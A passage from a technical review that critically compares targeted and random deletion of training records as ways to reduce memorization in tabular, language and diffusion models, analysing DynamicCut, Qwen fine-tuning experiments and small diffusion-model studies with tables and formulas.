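DynamicCut deletes the 10% of rows with the highest early scores rather than those with the highest replica counts. Fang and colleagues tested it on three tables with three models and averaged each result over five runs. With TabDDPM, it lowered the memorization ratio by 13.58% on Adult, by 6.66% on Shoppers (from 31.37% to about 29.3%) and by 3.31% on Default (from 19.33% to about 18.7%).

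The next table adds CTGAN and TVAE on two of the tables. The figures after the ± signs show the spread over runs.

| Table and model | Full data | After DynamicCut | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, TabDDPM | 31.01% ± 0.18 | 26.80% ± 1.03 | 13.58% |
| Adult, CTGAN | 21.68% ± 0.62 | 16.64% ± 0.27 | 23.25% |
| Adult, TVAE | 30.78% ± 0.41 | 25.93% ± 1.10 | 15.76% |
| Shoppers, CTGAN | 19.80% ± 1.15 | 19.64% ± 0.45 | 0.81% |
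| Shoppers, TVAE | 23.17% ± 0.77 | 22.65% ± 0.83 | 2.24% |

The evidence that DynamicCut substantially lowers the ratio comes almost entirely from Adult, where the reductions of four to five points are much larger than the spreads. On Shoppers, CTGAN's ratio fell by 0.16 points and TVAE's by 0.52, both less than the spread of the full-data runs. On Default, TabDDPM's ratio fell by about 0.6 points, not much more than its full-data spread of 0.45. Fang and colleagues conclude that DynamicCut is broadly effective, noting that the ratio fell for every combination of table and model. The consistent direction is some evidence of an effect, but their conclusion is too strong given how small the reductions on Shoppers and Default are relative to the spreads.

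The reported spreads may also be too small. If a single TabDDPM model trained on Adult generated five batches of 28,943 rows, random sampling alone would make the memorization ratio vary by about 0.27 points between batches, but the reported spread is 0.18. On Shoppers, which has fewer rows, sampling alone would give about 0.47, and the reported spread is 0.31. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a spread, so these figures are possible, but they suggest little variation between training runs. That is surprising for a model whose ratio fluctuates so much during training. Retraining on the same data may end at nearly the same ratio each time, or the five runs for the full-data model may have shared one trained model.

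The full-data figure for Adult, 31.01% ± 0.18, is identical to the one Fang and colleagues published in 2024, so they seem to have reused the earlier runs. The removal experiment started from a different figure, 31.33%, but the difference is too small to affect any comparison between the two sets of results.

### Whether early scores beat chance

The DynamicCut results do not include a comparison with random removal. The only available comparison is with the removal experiment on Adult, where deleting a random 10% of the rows lowered TabDDPM's memorization ratio by 15.9%. DynamicCut deleted the same share of rows from the same table and lowered the same model's ratio by 13.58%. The ratio ended at 26.80% after DynamicCut and 26.35% after random removal. This 0.45-point difference is smaller than the 1.03-point spread for DynamicCut alone, so the two methods are effectively tied.

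Choosing rows by replica count lowered the ratio to 19.35%, which is 7.45 points lower than with DynamicCut and 7.0 points lower than with random removal. Taken at face value, switching from final counts to early scores lost the whole benefit of choosing which rows to remove.

The claim that DynamicCut works better than deleting arbitrary rows from Adult depends on the random-removal result, which looks unreliable because Fang and colleagues did not measure it precisely. If the true ratio after removing a random 10% is closer to the random arm's average of 28.6%, DynamicCut beats random removal by 1.8 points. If random removal has no effect, DynamicCut beats it by more than four points.

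The early scores do rank rows better than chance. Their AUC of 76.52% on Adult corresponds to finding roughly a third of the true top 10%, compared with a tenth for a random draw. If the benefit grew in proportion to the number of top rows deleted, DynamicCut's result should have been about a quarter of the way from the random result to the replica-count result, at around 24.5%. The actual result was 26.80%, and deleting the rows the scores pick has not clearly lowered memorization more than deleting random rows would.

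The transfer experiments for CTGAN and TVAE are close to a controlled comparison. They compare deleting rows by TabDDPM's scores with deleting them by the model's own scores, both combined with TabCutMix. Both versions remove the same number of rows, so any difference between them must come from which rows were removed or from noise.

| Memorization ratio with TabCutMix | No rows deleted | Rows chosen by TabDDPM's scores | Rows chosen by the model's own scores |
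|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, CTGAN | 19.80% ± 0.48 | 19.71% ± 0.32 | 16.53% ± 0.88 |
| Adult, TVAE | 29.39% ± 0.58 | 28.68% ± 0.21 | 26.11% ± 0.45 |
| Shoppers, CTGAN | 19.06% ± 0.42 | 18.58% ± 0.43 | 18.71% ± 0.56 |
| Shoppers, TVAE | 20.81% ± 2.38 | 19.54% ± 0.95 | 20.30% ± 1.33 |

On Adult, deleting the rows chosen by TabDDPM's scores hardly changed CTGAN's ratio, while deleting the same number chosen by CTGAN's own scores lowered it by more than three points. TVAE shows a similar pattern. A smaller table alone cannot explain these reductions. TabDDPM's ranking is not random, but it should do at least as well as random removal unless it systematically avoids the rows that CTGAN and TVAE copy. Early scores therefore probably beat random removal for these two models on Adult.

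On Shoppers, the borrowed scores did better than the models' own, but by less than the spread between runs. On Default, the models' own scores were ahead by only about 0.2 points for both CTGAN and TVAE. The Shoppers figures contradict Fang and colleagues' statement that a model's own scores consistently gave the lowest ratios on all three tables. Outside Adult, there is no good evidence that the choice of rows made a difference.

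The case for targeted removal on Adult is therefore weakest for TabDDPM, the model for which Fang and colleagues designed the method. Even DynamicCutMix, which swaps fields as well as deleting records, only brought TabDDPM's ratio to 26.27%, almost exactly the same as random removal. These results give no reason to prefer early scores to replica counts for anyone who has time for a complete first training run, which takes about an hour on Adult.

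A revised version of the paper also compares DynamicCutMix with four methods that blend or swap rows without deleting any (Mixup, SMOTE, TabCutMix and TabCutMixPlus). It still lacks a random-deletion control. Five different random deletions of 10% of Adult, each followed by one training run of about 63 minutes, would take a little over five hours. If single runs vary by about one point, as they did after DynamicCut, the average of the five would have a standard error of less than half a point. That is precise enough to tell whether random removal lowers the ratio to 26% or leaves it near 31%.

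## Targeted and random removal compared in language and image models

The clearest comparison of targeted and random removal comes from language models. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B for one epoch on a million sequences of 128 tokens from each of five datasets. They ranked the sequences with their classifier, which predicts memorization before fine-tuning, deleted the top 1%, 5% or 10%, and fine-tuned the original base model again on the rest. As a control, they deleted a random 10%.

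### The results on five datasets

The table gives the memorization rate after each fine-tuning run.

| Dataset | Full data | Random 10% removed | Top 1% removed | Top 5% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (code) | 3.72% | 3.65% | 3.04% | 2.02% | 1.87% |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.45% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| FineWeb (web text) | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
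| PG-19 (books) | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0.003% | 0% | 0% |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.87% | 4.54% | 4.32% | 3.55% | 2.90% |

Targeted removal gave a lower rate than random removal on every dataset. Even deleting only the 10,000 highest-ranked sequences gave a lower rate than deleting 100,000 random ones. Borkar and colleagues did not test random removal at 1% or 5%, but this hardly matters because a smaller random deletion should change the rate less than the 10% deletion did.

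The 10% comparison on The Stack was repeated with three random seeds. The average rate was 3.71% on the full data, 3.65% after random removal and 1.86% after targeted removal, with standard deviations of at most 0.02 percentage points. The gap between random and targeted removal was about 90 times the largest standard deviation. In the tabular experiment on Adult, the gap at 10% was only two or three times the estimated noise.

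The language-model results are probably steadier because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters and the dataset is large. A random tenth of the million sequences should contain about 3,720 of the 37,200 memorized ones, give or take 60, so random selection can change the rate by only about 0.01 points.

The other four datasets have one run per condition. That is enough to trust the direction of the results, since even the smallest gap in relative terms, on WildChat, is 1.64 points. Random removal also had its largest absolute effect on WildChat, a drop of 0.33 points, probably because WildChat contains many repeated passages. Deleting a random tenth of the data removes about a tenth of the copies of each passage, so the model trains on it less often.

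The experiment leaves out the Enron emails, the study's sixth dataset and the one where personal information is the most obvious concern. It also counts only exact matches, so the zeros for FineWeb and PG-19 don't rule out near copies. When Borkar and colleagues accepted near-verbatim continuations on The Stack and WildChat, about three times as many sequences counted as memorized.

### Why the datasets differ

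The next table compares the size of the reduction with two properties of each dataset. The AUC is for Qwen, measured on data without duplicates.

| Dataset | Memorized sequences per million | Classifier AUC | Reduction relative to random removal, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 390 | 0.991 | 100% |
| PG-19 | 720 | 0.994 | 100% |
| OpenWebMath | 8,600 | 0.991 | 99% |
| The Stack | 37,200 | 0.972 | 49% |
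| WildChat | 48,700 | 0.899 | 36% |

When memorization is rare, a small deletion can cover all of it. FineWeb had 390 memorized sequences, far fewer than the 10,000 in the top 1%. On WildChat, deleting 10,000 sequences could not have lowered the memorization rate below about 3.9% even with a perfect ranking, and the actual rate was 4.32%.

But rarity cannot explain the results at 10%, because the 100,000 sequences removed outnumber the memorized ones in each of the five datasets. The memorization left on WildChat must come from sequences that the classifier ranked too low or that only the second model memorized.

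Ranking is harder on WildChat, where non-memorized sequences outnumber memorized ones by almost 20 to 1, so the classifier still puts many non-memorized sequences ahead of memorized ones despite an AUC of 0.899.

Repeated text explains much of the difficulty. In FineWeb, the memorized sequences include disclaimers from a research firm and copyright notices for property listings. OpenWebMath has a sign-up message from a test-preparation site and long runs of consecutive numbers, and The Stack has automatically generated code. The base model has often been trained on similar text, or learns it quickly, so the classifier's loss and gradient features detect it.

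WildChat's repeated text is less familiar to the base model. Among the WildChat sequences that Pythia-1.4B learned unusually slowly, the eight-token phrases in a memorized continuation appeared a median of about 5,600 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with a median of 84 for other sequences that were equally hard to learn.

The classifier could not account for duplicates because each of its six features depends only on one sequence and the base model. A passage gets the same score whether the dataset contains it once or a thousand times. When Borkar and colleagues kept the duplicates and added duplicate counts to the other features, the AUC for Qwen on WildChat was 0.972. Removing records by a ranking that includes duplicate counts would probably lower memorization on WildChat by more than the 36% in the table.

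Near-duplicates can also make a deletion less effective. Exact copies of a sequence get the same score, so the cutoff usually removes all of them, but a slightly different version may score just below it and stay in the data. The model can then still learn most of the passage.

### Text that the base model already completes

Deleting a sequence from the fine-tuning data does not undo what the model learned in pretraining, its earlier training on a much larger body of text. If the base model can already complete a software licence word for word, deleting the licence from the fine-tuning data only avoids reinforcing that ability, though training on other text may weaken it. To remove the ability by deletion, a developer would have to take the licence out of the pretraining data and retrain the base model.

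Deletion can have more effect on text that the base model can almost reproduce. Borkar and colleagues group together sequences with an average loss below 0.1 per token, which means the base model typically gives the correct next token a probability above 90%. These made up 25% of the sequences that Qwen memorized from The Stack and 11% of those from WildChat.

Pythia's public pretraining data helps explain this familiarity. For low-loss sequences from The Stack, the eight-token phrases in the continuation appeared a median of 97,500 times in that data, compared with medians of 637 or less for the other groups. Because the model has already learned part of such a sequence in pretraining, it only has to learn the rest in fine-tuning. Leaving the sequence out of the fine-tuning data may therefore be enough to prevent an exact completion, provided no similar text remains.

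The memorization rates in the removal experiment may include text that the base model could already complete, which Borkar and colleagues excluded when training and testing the classifier. Their test results imply that Qwen memorized about 2.0% of a second sample of a million sequences from The Stack, whereas the removal experiment starts from 3.72%. The two figures nearly agree for PG-19 and WildChat, but for OpenWebMath they are 0.36% and 0.86%. Random samples of a million sequences should not differ this much by chance, so text the base model already knew is a plausible explanation.

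If the memorization rate after removal is measured only on the remaining sequences, deleting a sequence the model already knew lowers the rate even though the model can still complete it. The comparison with random removal is still fair as a count of memorized training sequences, but it may overstate how much text the model can no longer reproduce.

Already-known text could also explain why so much memorization remains on The Stack. In the second million sequences, the classifier's top 10% contained 86% of the memorized ones. If deletion had removed the same share in the main experiment, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6% instead of 1.87%. The classifier's training data contained no already-known text, so the classifier may have ranked much of that text too low. But this explanation is incomplete, because almost no memorization remained on OpenWebMath. The second model may also have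 memorized sequences from The Stack that the first one did not.

Later training can also make a model reproduce text that it saw earlier but did not reproduce at the time. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) call this assisted memorization in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on encyclopedia text with email addresses inserted once each. They could not extract some of the addresses soon after the model saw them, but could after it had trained on other text.

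Across their runs, the researchers found 177 such addresses. For each one, they deleted text containing matching names from the training data used just before the address appeared, then repeated that stage of training. Only 10 of the 177 appeared again. The experiment covered only fine-tuning, but the researchers argue that fine-tuning can bring out personal information from pretraining in the same way.

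Targeted removal is poorly suited to this problem. A memorization score estimates whether the model will memorize a given record. The text that leads the model to output someone else's address may never be memorized itself, so it could rank low and stay in the data.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Borkar and colleagues did not test removal from pretraining data, because pretraining at scale costs too much. Their scoring method would not transfer directly, since it needs a base model that already predicts text well. At the start of pretraining, the parameters are random, so the losses are a poor guide to what the finished model will memorize. A smaller model or an early checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) could supply the scores instead, but they cite earlier work that found both unreliable for predicting memorization in a large pretrained model.

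How much a model memorizes also depends on the stage of training. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued pretraining from different checkpoints, with new sequences inserted at controlled frequencies. Later checkpoints were more likely to memorize the sequences word for word. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, when the model memorizes readily. The model might retain little of the same sequence if it saw it early in pretraining.

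The best evidence on deletion from pretraining data comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They tested whether the models could complete the first 50 tokens of every document when given the first 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these sequences.

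In one experiment, researchers deleted every exact occurrence of the sequences a language model had completed, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them, depending on its size. Even after a much stricter filter deleted any 50-token stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the model still completed about 1% of them.

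Near-duplicates explain many of the survivors. The researchers searched the original data for versions of a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates of every one. Small differences had let these escape the filter. With stricter filters, more of the remaining completions were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen the exact text.

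Liu and colleagues compared filters of different strictness, not targeted and random removal, so their results can't show how much of the reduction came from choosing the right sequences. The second model might also have failed to complete some sequences just because it came from a new training run. But the test directly measures whether a model can reproduce text after that text is deleted from the training data, which a memorization rate for the remaining data does not. Deleting only the flagged copy of a passage won't reliably stop a model from reproducing it if the pretraining data contains other versions.

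The Qwen results also may not apply to larger models, because Borkar and colleagues tested removal only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When they fine-tuned Qwen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the full data, the memorization rate grew roughly as a power of model size. They estimate that a model ten times larger memorizes 2.7 times as much of The Stack and 6.8 times as much of FineWeb. The FineWeb estimate is fairly precise, but the 95% interval for The Stack runs from about 1.4 to 5.2 times. Larger models therefore have more memorized sequences to remove, so deleting a fixed share of the data might achieve less.

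### Planted strings in small language models

Patel and Shanbhag tested deletion with GenDataCarto, their method based on forget events. They planted unique test strings, called canaries, in synthetic text and trained a small LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time. The strings were extractable 100% of the time before deletion and 40% of the time after the researchers deleted the top-scoring 5% of examples and retrained.

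The experiment had no random-removal arm, but the effect of random removal can be estimated. If each string appeared once, deleting a random 5% of the examples would remove about 5% of the strings and leave extraction at around 95%. If the strings appeared several times, random removal would probably reduce extraction even less. Extraction actually fell to 40%, a much larger drop, so the scores probably identified many of the planted strings.

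The size of the effect is uncertain. Patel and Shanbhag do not report the size of the text collection, the number of planted strings or the variation between runs. If there were only five strings, for example, 40% would mean that two remained extractable. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of more than 40% after deleting 10% of the data, but the main text gives 60% after deleting 5%.

In their test on GPT-2 Small, they planted two strings in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and halved the weight of high-scoring examples in training instead of deleting them. They report a 30% reduction in "benchmark leakage", measured by how well the model recalls held-out validation text. This is a strange measure of memorization, because held-out text should not be in the training data.

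The forget-event threshold, which Patel and Shanbhag set at a loss of 4.7055, is also very loose. If this is the usual average loss per token, a record counts as learned when the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 0.9%. A model can reach that level without coming close to memorizing the record. GenDataCarto therefore adds some support for targeted deletion in a toy setting, but much less than the Qwen experiment does.

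### Removing ten images from a diffusion model

For image models, the closest experiment is by Sule and colleagues. They trained a diffusion model on 1,024 ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, then removed the ten most-memorized images, about 1% of the data, and trained again.

The retrained model copied less at the end of training. Sule and colleagues plot the reduction but do not quantify it. They found similar results with flow matching, a related method in which the network learns how to move from noise to an image. They also repeated both experiments with 128 images, where removing ten deletes almost 8% of the data.

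The experiment does not include a run with images removed at random, because the researchers designed it mainly to test loss curvature. They still conclude that removing the most-memorized images is worthwhile for improving generalization, but two training runs without that control cannot support so strong a claim.

Their other results roughly substitute for the missing control. The diffusion model trained on all 1,024 images reached a peak memorization ratio of 19.9%. The model trained on the first 512 of those images reached 85.0%, and one trained on 2,048 images reached 0.57%. If the order of the images is unrelated to how easily a model memorizes them, going from 1,024 to 512 is similar to deleting half the data at random. That reduction raised the peak by an average of about 1.3 percentage points for every ten images removed.

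Deleting ten random images would therefore probably have raised the ratio slightly. The ratio fell when the ten most-memorized images were deleted, so the smaller dataset is unlikely to have caused the drop. Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Sule and colleagues trained only one diffusion model on each full dataset and report no repeated removal runs.

As with tables, some of the reduction is automatic, because the model can't copy images removed from its training data. At the peak, the full model produced about 1,990 copies in 10,000 generated images, or roughly two for each training image, and the ten most-copied images had more than that. Without the number of copies per image, it is impossible to tell whether the model also copied the remaining images less.

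The training of these models was far from normal practice. The 1,024-image model was trained for two million updates of 128 images each, so it processed each photograph about 250,000 times. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, a model trained in the usual way on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images produced no replicas, so deleting images could not have lowered the ratio.

No published experiment seems to compare targeted and random removal in a generative image model. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Carlini, Papernot and colleagues included random removal, but it used classifiers.

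In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, researchers gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images a random label and trained a model to generate images from those labels. More than 65% of its output consisted of replicas, an unusual result that leaves enough copying for a larger test of targeted removal. The test would delete the 5,000 most-copied images and compare the result with several random deletions of the same size. This would show whether targeted removal works for image models beyond these very small training sets.

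## How much data must be removed for a given reduction

Each deleted record is one the model could have learned from, so developers want to reduce copying with as few deletions as possible. If a few records account for most of the copying, deleting them should reduce it as much as deleting far more records at random. The amount of data this saves depends on how concentrated the copying is.

### The share of copying from the top records

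Sort the $N$ training records by replica count, from highest to lowest, and call the sorted counts $c_{(1)} \ge c_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge c_{(N)}$. The share of all copying that comes from the top fraction $p$ of records is

$$C(p) = \frac{\sum_{i \le pN} c_{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{(i)}}$$

If deletion changed nothing else, targeted removal of a fraction $p$ would eliminate $C(p)$ of the copies, and random removal would eliminate about $p$.

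Take an invented training set of 1,000 records, and a model that produces 2,000 replicas in 10,000 generated samples.

| Records, by rank | Replicas of each | Replicas in the group | $C(p)$ at the end of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 40 | 400 | 20% at p = 1% |
| 11–50 | 15 | 600 | 50% at p = 5% |
| 51–100 | 6 | 300 | 65% at p = 10% |
| 101–200 | 3 | 300 | 80% at p = 20% |
| 201–600 | 1 | 400 | 100% at p = 60% |
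| 601–1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% at p = 100% |

Deleting the top 50 records eliminates half of the copies. Random deletion would take about 500 records to do the same. The advantage shrinks as more records are removed, because each additional record has fewer copies than the ones before it. Targeted removal eliminates 20 times as many copies as random removal when 1% of records are removed, but only 4 times as many at 20%.

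Ranking records and counting their replicas in the same batch of generated samples inflates $C(p)$. On Adult, even if the model were equally likely to copy every row, the top 5% of rows would account for about 30% of replicas, the top 10% for about 46% and the top 20% for about 78%. Ranking the records on one batch and counting their replicas in a second batch from the same model would give a better estimate. Under equal copying, those shares would then be about 5%, 10% and 20%.

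Noisy counts may also explain why deleting the top 20% of Adult rows by replica count did no better than deleting the top 10%. At a memorization ratio of 31%, a generated batch as large as the training set should contain replicas of at most about 27% of the training rows. The lower half of the top 20% is therefore probably mostly rows with one replica or none, and a single replica is weak evidence that the next model will copy that row again.

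### What the percentage is a share of

The prediction that random removal eliminates about $p$ of the copying applies to the number of copies. Researchers report percentages, and the predicted change in a percentage also depends on its denominator.

For language models, the memorization rate is the share of the remaining training sequences that are memorized. Deleting a random 10% of sequences removes about 10% of the memorized ones, so the rate should barely change. Targeted removal multiplies the rate by $(1 - C(p))/(1 - p)$, where $C(p)$ here is the share of all memorized sequences that are deleted. In the invented example, if a record counts as memorized when it has at least three replicas, 200 of the 1,000 records (20%) are memorized. Deleting 100 records at random leaves about 180 memorized records out of 900, which is still 20%. Deleting the 100 most-memorized records leaves 100 out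 of 900, or about 11%.

For tabular and image models, the memorization ratio is a share of generated samples, and the retrained model generates as many samples as the first one did. The samples that used to copy a deleted record have to turn into something else, which may be a copy of another record. Suppose they copy the remaining records as often as the rest of the output does. A memorization ratio of $f$ then falls to

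$$f' = \frac{f\,(1 - C(p))}{1 - f\,C(p)}$$

In the example, deleting the top 100 records frees 1,300 samples. Of the other 8,700, 700 (about 8%) are replicas. If 8% of the freed samples are also replicas, the ratio falls from 20% to 8%, a relative reduction of 60% instead of 65%.

The shortfall grows as $f$ approaches 100%, because when nearly all of the output is copied, deleting some of the originals mostly moves the copying to other rows. Fang and colleagues tested TabDDPM on Wilt, a table of measurements from satellite images of trees, and found a memorization ratio of 98.48%. Even if the deleted rows accounted for 65% of the copying, the formula gives a ratio of 95.8% after removal. The measured ratio was 97.17% with TabCutMix alone and 96.59% when the researchers also deleted rows.

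Removing 10% of a dataset at random leaves a smaller sample of the same data, so the retrained model should copy about as much as any model trained on that many records. There is no reason to expect its memorization ratio to fall by 10%.

### How well the prediction fits language models

For a test that gives a yes or no for each sequence, $C(p)$ equals recall. The predicted relative reductions in the table come from the formula for the memorization rate, using the recall that Borkar and colleagues measured for Qwen-2.5 1.5B on their second sample. The table compares these predictions with the reductions they obtained by deleting sequences from the first sample.

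| Dataset | Top 1%, predicted / actual | Top 5%, predicted / actual | Top 10%, predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 71% / 48% | 87% / 83% | 96% / 99% |
| The Stack | 29% / 18% | 74% / 46% | 84% / 50% |
| WildChat | 8% / 11% | 21% / 27% | 30% / 40% |

Recall only roughly predicts how much removing records will reduce memorization. On WildChat, removal worked better than predicted, probably because deleting some copies of a repeated passage also makes the model less likely to memorize the remaining copies. On The Stack, it worked much worse than predicted, likely in part because the base model already knew some of the text.

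Returns diminish quickly on The Stack. Deleting the first 1% of sequences lowered the memorization rate by 0.68 percentage points, and deleting the next 4% lowered it by about 0.26 points per 1% of the data. Going from 5% to 10% meant deleting another 50,000 sequences but lowered the rate by only 0.15 points, or 0.03 points per 1%.

Halving the memorization rate required removing less than 1% of the data on FineWeb and PG-19, slightly more than 1% on OpenWebMath and about 10% on The Stack. On WildChat, removing 10% was not enough. With Pythia, the top 20% of WildChat contained 56% of the memorized sequences, so deleting that 20% would leave 44% of them in 80% of the data and lower the rate by only 45%. In the tabular experiment on Adult, no deletion up to 20% halved the memorization ratio.

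### Equal reductions on Adult

On the Adult dataset, deleting the most-memorized 5% of rows lowered Fang and colleagues' memorization ratio by 16.63%, slightly more than the 15.90% from deleting a random 10%. In this comparison, targeted removal seems to need half as much data for a similar reduction, about 1,450 rows instead of 2,890.

Other comparisons from the same experiment give different results. Deleting a random 20% of records lowered the ratio by 11.81%, less than deleting the targeted 5% did, so matching the targeted removal would take more than four times as many random deletions. No random removal came close to the 38% reduction from deleting the most-memorized 10%.

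The 15.90% is also probably mostly noise. Even with perfect measurements, an exchange rate found at one size would not apply at another, because $C(p)$ flattens as $p$ grows.

For the language models, the amount of random removal needed to match targeted removal cannot be calculated reliably. On The Stack, deleting a random 10% of the data lowered the memorization rate by about 2%, while deleting the most-memorized 1% lowered it by 18%. A linear extrapolation suggests that random removal would have to delete about 97% of the data to match. Nobody has tested this, and the extrapolation has no theoretical basis because random removal is not expected to lower the rate. On FineWeb, the rate rose slightly after random removal, so the same calculation gives a negative amount of data. It makes more sense to compare the two methods at the same deletion size.

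### Tests of removal fractions from 1% to 20%

Fang and colleagues varied the fraction of records removed in DynamicCutMix, which deletes records based on early scores and also mixes fields as TabCutMix does. The table gives TabDDPM's memorization ratio, its spread across runs, and its relative reduction from the full-data model. The second row shows mixing without deletion.

| Rows deleted | Shoppers | Adult |
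|---|---|---|
| None, no mixing | 31.37% ± 0.31 | 31.01% ± 0.18 |
| None, mixing only | 25.56% ± 1.17 (−18.5%) | 27.55% ± 0.19 (−11.2%) |
| 1% | 29.44% ± 0.83 (−6.2%) | 28.26% ± 1.71 (−8.9%) |
| 3% | 29.46% ± 0.95 (−6.1%) | 27.75% ± 0.72 (−10.5%) |
| 5% | 28.43% ± 1.76 (−9.4%) | 27.63% ± 1.41 (−10.9%) |
| 10% | 24.24% ± 2.83 (−22.7%) | 26.27% ± 0.57 (−15.3%) |
| 20% | 29.40% ± 0.40 (−6.3%) | 26.09% ± 0.82 (−15.9%) |

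On Shoppers, the reduction rises to 22.73% when 10% of the rows are deleted, then drops to 6.28% at 20%. Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to less precise filtering, since a longer list includes rows that the model rarely copies. That would explain why the second 10% adds little, but imprecision alone should not undo the earlier gain, because the top 20% includes the top 10%. Newly exposed rows or the smaller training set could push the ratio back up, though a five-point rise from deleting another 10% of the rows would be surprising.

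Mixing alone lowered the ratio on Shoppers by 18.5%, but mixing and deleting 1% of the rows, about a hundred, lowered it by only 6.2%. It is hard to see how deleting so few rows could make that difference. The runs may have differed in some other way, or the ratio may vary more between runs than the reported spreads suggest.

The 10% result may be partly luck. It has the widest spread in the table, and it is only 1.3 points below mixing alone, about one standard error if each figure averages five independent runs. Fang and colleagues also use this result as the default in their tests of warm-up length and of how to average the early scores. Across those two tests and the test of removal fraction, all eight alternatives gave higher ratios on Shoppers. If the default runs happened to come out low, the 10% fraction, the default warm-up and the default averaging would all look best.

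Adult shows a smoother pattern. Deleting 1% to 5% of the rows did no better than mixing alone, and deleting 10% or 20% lowered the ratio by a further 1.3 to 1.5 points. Fang and colleagues describe 10% as the best fraction on both tables, but 20% was slightly better on Adult, by much less than the spread. A good ranking should give the largest gain per row from the first rows deleted, so the late improvement doesn't fit one.

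Deletion can also make mixing less effective. On Cardio, a table of patients' cardiovascular examinations, mixing alone lowered the ratio from 24.63% to 23.05%, while mixing with deletion lowered it only to 24.07%. These tests do not support 10% as a general rule. They also all use early scores, so they provide little evidence about how much to delete when records are ranked by final replica counts.

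### Smaller training sets lead to more copying

Deleting records also shrinks the training set, which makes diffusion models copy more. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) trained the same model on random subsets of CIFAR-10. After the usual 4,000 epochs, the model copied almost nothing when trained on 10,000 or 20,000 images, but it copied noticeably when trained on 5,000 or 2,000. After 40,000 epochs on 1,000 images, more than 90% of its output was copied from the training set.

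The paper also states the hypothesis that training on a subset of a dataset gives at least as high a memorization ratio as training on the full set, provided that both are samples from the same distribution. This applies to random removal. Targeted removal does not leave a random sample, because it takes out the records that are easiest to copy, so the ratio can be lower. For the ratio to fall, however, the effect of removing those records must outweigh any increase caused by the smaller training set.

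Two papers from 2025 explain part of the effect by when copying begins during training. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* found that, for a network of fixed size trained on CelebA faces, the number of training updates before copying began grew in proportion to the number of images. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* reports the same proportionality and suggests measuring when copying starts on small datasets, then extrapolating to decide when to stop training on a larger one.

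By this rule, deleting 10% of the images makes copying start after 10% fewer updates. If the researcher retrains for the same number of updates, the model spends longer in the period when it copies. If the researcher keeps the same number of epochs, the number of updates also falls by 10%, and the two changes cancel out.

Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2023 researchers kept the number of epochs fixed and still found more copying in smaller subsets. Network size also matters. When they made the network two and a half times wider, the largest training set that gave at least 90% replicas grew from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* offers a theoretical reason. In its proofs, the network built to reproduce the training data grows roughly in proportion to the number of records, while the size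 of the network built to model the underlying distribution does not depend on that number. With fewer records, a network of a given size can therefore come closer to reproducing them all.

In their 2026 ImageNet experiments, Sule and colleagues found that the change can be abrupt. They trained the same diffusion model on six nested sets of images and generated 10,000 samples at each checkpoint.

| Training images | Updates when sustained copying began | Memorization ratio reached |
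|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,000 | 99.8% |
| 256 | 5,000 | 95.5% |
| 512 | 7,000 | 85.0% |
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 19.9% |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | 0.57% |
| 4,096 | Never | 3 copies at one checkpoint |

The first two ratios come from the first checkpoint above 95%, and the next three are peak values. With 512 or more images, the start of copying moved back by more than the proportional rule predicts.

The effect of shrinking the training set depends on where a dataset falls in this table. Between 512 and 1,024 images, the ratio is very sensitive to size. By linear interpolation, deleting a random 10% of the 1,024 images would raise the peak from about 20% to 33%. Removing the most-memorized 10% instead would offset that increase only if those images accounted for about 40% of the copying. With 4,096 images, there is almost no copying to remove, and losing a tenth of them would probably make little difference.

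*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) used a relatively small dataset because it was difficult to get both good images and eventual memorization within a feasible amount of training. Most practical image datasets are much larger, and the paper conjectures that copying would take longer to appear on them than any reasonable training budget allows.

For tables the size of Adult, a modest deletion probably has little effect. In 2024 experiments with TabSyn, Fang and colleagues found a strong dependence on size only after extreme cuts, and deleting 20% of Adult still leaves more than 23,000 rows. The effect may be weaker still in the language-model experiments, because the model trained on each sequence only once during fine-tuning, and deleting some sequences does not make it train on the rest more often.

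## Why records that were safe become exposed after a removal

Deleting some training records can expose others that were safe, because how exposed a record is depends on the other records the model trained on. Predicting the effect of a removal from the deleted records' share of copying misses this, since it assumes that the remaining records stay as they were. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues named this the onion effect in 2022, because removing one layer of exposed records uncovers another. They studied image classifiers and measured exposure by membership inference, not copying. The evidence from generative models is thinner and harder to interpret.

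### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The researchers used the LiRA attack to score all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained 200,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the images, and recorded how often the attack correctly predicted whether a classifier had trained on a given image. Each classifier took 16 seconds to train on a GPU, so the scoring took about 1,000 GPU-hours. The most exposed images were generally outliers, such as unusual photographs, and some had the wrong label.

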